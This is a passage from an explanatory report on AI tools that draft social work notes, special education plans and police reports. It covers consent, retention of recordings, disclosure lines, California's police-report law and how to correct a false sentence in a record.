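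Since August 2025, Illinois has let licensed therapists, including clinical social workers, use AI to prepare records such as therapy notes, but they must keep full responsibility for the output. If the tool records or transcribes sessions, the client must first agree in writing. The law does not require employers to give therapists time to check the output.

More rules for British professionals are likely. In September 2026 a government commission on AI in healthcare published its recommendations, and Fitness to Practise News' *AI healthcare regulation report highlights need for professional standards and clear accountability* (2026) focused on professional standards and accountability. PSA (2026), which oversees Britain's health and care regulators, then committed with 38 regulators and registers to develop shared principles on AI. These bodies have not yet settled how much checking a signer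 must do.

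## Telling the person, keeping the evidence and correcting the record

Courts and regulators usually become involved after a false record has caused harm. The person described in the record can often catch the mistake much earlier because she knows what she said. She can do this only if she knows that software drafted the record and reads it while the evidence still exists.

### Notice and consent

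Notice means telling someone what will happen to her information, while consent means asking her permission and accepting a refusal. A British council may not need consent to use personal data, but it must give notice. Under data protection law, consent may not count as freely given when a public authority has much more power than the person it is asking.

A worker can take notes without recording the conversation, so she should ask permission to record even if her employer has another legal basis for processing the data. About a dozen American states, including California, generally prohibit recording a private conversation unless everyone taking part agrees.

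If a teacher drafts a plan from test scores, there is no recording to refuse, and notice matters most. She can mention the tool in the invitation to the IEP meeting, label the draft, and explain at the meeting which parts the software worded. For a home visit, the worker should send the information beforehand, in the person's own language or an easy-read version, and ask again before she switches anything on:

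> I'd like to record this so that software can write a first draft of my notes. I'll check the draft, though I may miss things, so I'll send you a copy within a week. We'll keep the recording until you've had time to point out mistakes. You can say no, and I'll write notes by hand. Saying no won't count against you, and you can ask me to stop at any time.

Anyone else in the room, such as a grandmother or an interpreter, needs to hear this too.

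### What carers, parents and students have said

The survey experiment by Meers and colleagues is the most detailed evidence on how the public sees these tools in social care. They recruited 1,127 carers in England through an online panel and excluded 25 who failed an attention check. Participants read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an hour-long assessment at home. In one version, the social worker typed notes. In another, software recorded the conversation and wrote a summary, which the worker checked and corrected. In the third, the worker used the software's summary without checking it.

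Participants then rated nine statements about fairness. The table gives the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed, for five of them.

| Statement | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| Treated Alex as a person | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
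| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

Average ratings for typed notes and the checked summary did not differ significantly on six of the nine statements. But checking did not remove the worry about privacy, and people still thought the AI version treated Alex less like a person.

The participants weren't a representative sample. About half cared for someone who had been through a needs assessment, but only 10% had been through one themselves, and all were judging an imaginary visit. The scenario also described a check meant to ensure an accurate summary. In experiments, doctors who checked drafts left many errors in place, so a council that promises families a "fully checked" note is promising more than it can deliver.

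The descriptions of Alex's meeting didn't mention permission, but many participants raised it in their comments. Those who were cautiously in favour wanted the person to consent, receive the summary and be able to correct it. One wrote that offering the chance to make corrections "should be done automatically". Others doubted whether vulnerable people could consent at all, and one said an AI assessment would make them nervous.

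Nearly two-thirds of the US parents and students in CDT's survey approved of using AI in special education plans. The survey covered 336 parents and 394 students, according to K-12 Dive, so either group's share could be off by about five percentage points. At that rate, a teacher with 15 students would have about five families who wouldn't call it a good idea. CDT recommends that schools discuss their use of AI with parents and students so that families can raise concerns.

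Parents have started using AI too. Stone, in *Parents Are Bringing AI to the IEP Meeting. How Should Teachers Respond?*, describes parents who paste a plan into a chatbot to translate the jargon or draft questions. Some now bring 20 or 30 pages of AI text to the meeting. Elizabeth Laird of CDT says parents across the country are asking whether and how schools use AI. Olivia Coleman, the researcher who is reviewing old IEPs for repeated wording, points out that schools can't force parents to disclose their AI use, but teachers can set an example by disclosing their own.

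### People who cannot easily refuse

People may agree to a recording because refusing seems risky. A mother under investigation knows the social worker could recommend taking her baby away, and an adult who needs help washing knows the assessor influences how many hours of care he gets.

The worker can make refusal easier by asking before the day of the visit, so the person has time to think or talk to someone. She should bring a notebook and not mention how much time the software saves. If the person refuses, the file should say only "notes taken by hand", because a later reader might treat "declined recording" as a lack of cooperation. Managers can count refusals. If a team asks 100 families and nobody refuses, the manager should suspect that people don't feel able to, because many carers in the survey had doubts about privacy.

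A child may be uncomfortable being recorded even if a parent has given permission. Ellis, the boy in the invented case note, was already choosing his words because his mother could hear him, and a phone on the table might have made him say less. If an adult lacks the mental capacity to decide whether to agree to being recorded, the law in England and Wales requires the worker to act in that person's best interests, and a recording that mainly saves the worker time will be hard to justify on that basis.

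A recording can also protect the person against a false note, and she loses that protection if she refuses to be recorded. The worker can tell her this and offer her a copy.

### How long to keep the recording and the draft

There are strong reasons to delete audio quickly. A recording of a home visit can capture children, visitors and arguments in the next room. Hackers could steal it, and police or the other side in a court case could demand it. Data protection law also forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, and some people will agree to a recording only if it will be deleted soon.

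The case for keeping the recording is that without it nobody can settle a dispute about what was said. A 30-day deletion setting would have erased the recording of the mother who dozed on her sofa before the false sentence entered the chronology at six weeks. If the child protection conference took place at 11 weeks, a 60-day setting would have erased it before then too.

It is better to tie deletion to events. The council could keep the audio until the person has had the note for 28 days and it has made any decision that relies on the visit. Any dispute should stop the deletion. American schools may not destroy a student's records while a parent's request to see them is outstanding. In the UK it is a crime to erase personal data to keep it from someone who has asked for it and is entitled to see it.

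Sending the note promptly helps more than a long retention period. If the mother had received it within a week, she could have objected before anyone else used it. But a copy of Ellis's note could put him or his mother in danger if her partner read it, and UK law lets a council withhold social work data where disclosure would be likely to cause serious harm.

The tool's first draft is smaller and less intrusive than the audio, and it shows which sentences the signer changed. But it also preserves statements she rightly deleted, such as the invented report of suicidal thoughts. An organisation that keeps first drafts should store them apart from the case file, mark them as unchecked and limit who can open them.

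### California's law on police reports

Police officers in the United States use similar software to draft reports from body camera audio. California regulates this through Senate Bill 524, which became section 13663 of the California Penal Code on 1 January 2026. The law doesn't cover IEPs or case notes, but schools and councils could copy most of it. Each police agency must have a policy under which:

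- the report names every AI program used and states prominently, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence";
- the officer signs to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct;
- the agency keeps the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report;
- a log kept for the same period identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

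A draft doesn't count as the officer's statement. Social work could usefully adopt the same rule for text that a signer deletes. The software company may not sell the agency's data or use it for its own purposes, but it may access the data to fix faults and improve accuracy.

The section requires the log to identify the footage but doesn't require the agency to keep that footage. As introduced, *Senate Bill No. 524* (California Legislature, 2025) would also have preserved later edits, but the final version preserves only the first draft. The definition includes software that drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover an officer who types notes into a chatbot. The section sets no penalty.

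The law changed at least one product. In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, reported that Axon's widely sold Draft One was designed not to save its first draft or later versions. Axon then added a way to keep the first draft, which an administrator has to switch on, according to its *Draft One User Guide* (2026). Another setting deletes the draft when the footage is deleted, and Axon warns customers that this would breach the law if the agency keeps its reports longer than the footage.

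Draft One doesn't store the details that an officer types or dictates for a draft. If the first draft contains a claim that isn't in the footage, nobody can tell from Draft One's records whether the officer supplied it or the software invented it. Officers can delete the disclosure line, although the log still shows that they used the tool. They must type their name under a statement that they reviewed the report, but they can first copy up to half of the draft in short pieces.

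There is little evidence of how well police have complied with the law, and no audit of compliance or court ruling under it appears to have been published in its first 11 months. In *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department told staff in December about the coming rules. On 31 December, the San Diego Police Department explained the new law in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) and told officers that no generative AI was authorised for writing reports. Seven months later, the department asked suppliers for information about a generative AI tool for writing reports and estimated a contract at $500,000 to $3 million, according to McWhinney (2026), in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*.

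### A disclosure line that helps the reader

A vague disclosure of AI use led an Arizona court to release a man arrested for drunk driving. The trooper's report of the arrest, made on 29 October 2026, ended with a disclosure that it "was generated with assistance from Truleo AI" and reflected the officer's own observations. According to Henderson (2026), *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, the court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations, so he could not find probable cause. The case may still go ahead.

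The troopers' department requires them to check each draft against the camera footage, its representative told ABC News (*DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*, 2026). But the disclosure on the report didn't mention this check. California's sentence wouldn't have helped either, since "either fully or in part" doesn't show whether anyone checked the draft. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that the county prosecutor's office later emailed police agencies about these disclosures.

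The case could discourage honesty, because an officer who had left the line out might have had no trouble. A requirement to disclose therefore needs a log behind it, so that hiding the use of AI is riskier than admitting it. The line itself should tell the reader which parts came from the software and who checked them. For a case note, it might read:

> [Tool name] drafted the account of the conversation from a recording made with Ms Hall's agreement. I checked the statements about the baby's safety against the recording and read the rest once. I wrote "Seen" and "My view" without AI. We sent Ms Hall a copy on 14 September 2026. To see the recording or ask for a correction, contact [name and number].

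For an IEP, the teacher could write:

> Ms Ortiz used [tool name] to write the present levels section from the test scores listed there, and she checked each score. The team, including the parents, chose the goals and services at its meeting on 4 December 2026.

### The right to see and change a record

American parents can inspect their child's education records under FERPA, the student privacy law, and the school must comply within 45 days. Under IDEA, it must also do so before any IEP meeting. If a parent thinks a record is inaccurate or misleading, she can ask the school to amend it. If the school refuses, she can have a hearing. The school may run the hearing itself if the person in charge has no direct interest in the result. If she loses, she can add a statement to the record, and the school must include it whenever it discloses the disputed part.

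Records held by child protection agencies fall under state law instead. Federal funding rules require states to let people appeal an official finding of abuse or neglect, but correcting a sentence in a case note may be harder.

In the UK, anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them and ask it to correct anything inaccurate. The organisation normally has a month to respond to either request and can take two more if the request is complex. The person can also ask it to restrict its use of the data while it checks for inaccuracies. If it refuses to make the correction, they can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office or go to court.

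US and UK law both treat opinions differently from facts. Under FERPA, a parent can't use the amendment process to overturn a grade or a professional's opinion. A parent who disagrees with a school's evaluation can ask for an independent one at public expense, and the school must either provide it or defend its own at a hearing. The UK's Data Protection Act defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". "Ms Hall slept beside the baby" can therefore be inaccurate, but "In my view, Ms Hall underestimates the risks" is accurate if the social worker holds that view, even a mistaken one, and the record makes clear that it is hers.

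AI drafting complicates the distinction between fact and opinion. If the software wrote "Ms Hall showed limited insight" and the social worker signed without noticing, the record attributes to the worker an opinion she never formed. Ms Hall can reasonably argue that this is a factual error about what the worker thought. If a genuine opinion rests on a false fact, the fact has to be corrected and whoever gave the opinion has to decide whether they still hold it.

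### Correcting one sentence

Suppose that the social worker visited Ms Hall on 7 September 2026 and that this time the council kept the recording. Ms Hall sees the sentence about the sofa for the first time at the conference on 23 November, and says it is false. The council could then take these steps:

1. On the same day, it stops the deletion of the recording and marks the sentence as disputed wherever it appears.
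2. Someone who didn't sign the note listens to the passage. The original social worker has left, but the council asks her too.
3. The reviewer puts the correction at the top of the original note, where a hurried reader will see it. The old wording stays accessible, because a court may need to know what the conference relied on.
4. The reviewer reads every later document in the file. Searching for the original words won't work, because the chronology's "Unsafe sleeping (sofa)" shares only one of them, and the minute that Ms Hall "does not accept the concern" shares none.
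5. The author of the assessment reconsiders its conclusion, and the professionals meet again to decide whether the child protection plan is still justified.
6. The council sends the correction to everyone who received the error and tells Ms Hall what it has done.

UK law requires organisations that correct personal data to tell everyone they shared it with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. FERPA has no equivalent rule, but schools must log most disclosures to outsiders and can use the log to work out whom to tell.

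The correction note might read:

> **Correction, 4 December 2026.** The note of 7 September said that Ms Hall "had fallen asleep on the sofa with the baby". This is false. In the recording, she says that she dozed on the sofa while the baby slept in the cot. AI software drafted the sentence and the social worker signed the note without correcting it. The chronology of 19 October, the assessment of 9 November and the conference minutes of 23 November repeated or relied on this sentence. We have corrected all three. The assessment's author has withdrawn her view that Ms Hall put the baby in danger. Ms Hall's denial at the conference was accurate. The conference will reconsider the plan on 10 December. We have sent this note to Ms Hall, her GP, the health visitor and the police. Please replace any earlier copy.

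If the recording no longer exists, the council can write that Ms Hall disputes the statement, that an AI tool drafted it, that nobody can now check it, and that no one should rely on it without other evidence. The council shouldn't write that the statement is false, because it doesn't know that.

Someone should also rerun any AI summary of the file, because a summary made before the correction will still contain the error. The new summary can repeat the error if the software reads an old copy of the assessment from another folder.
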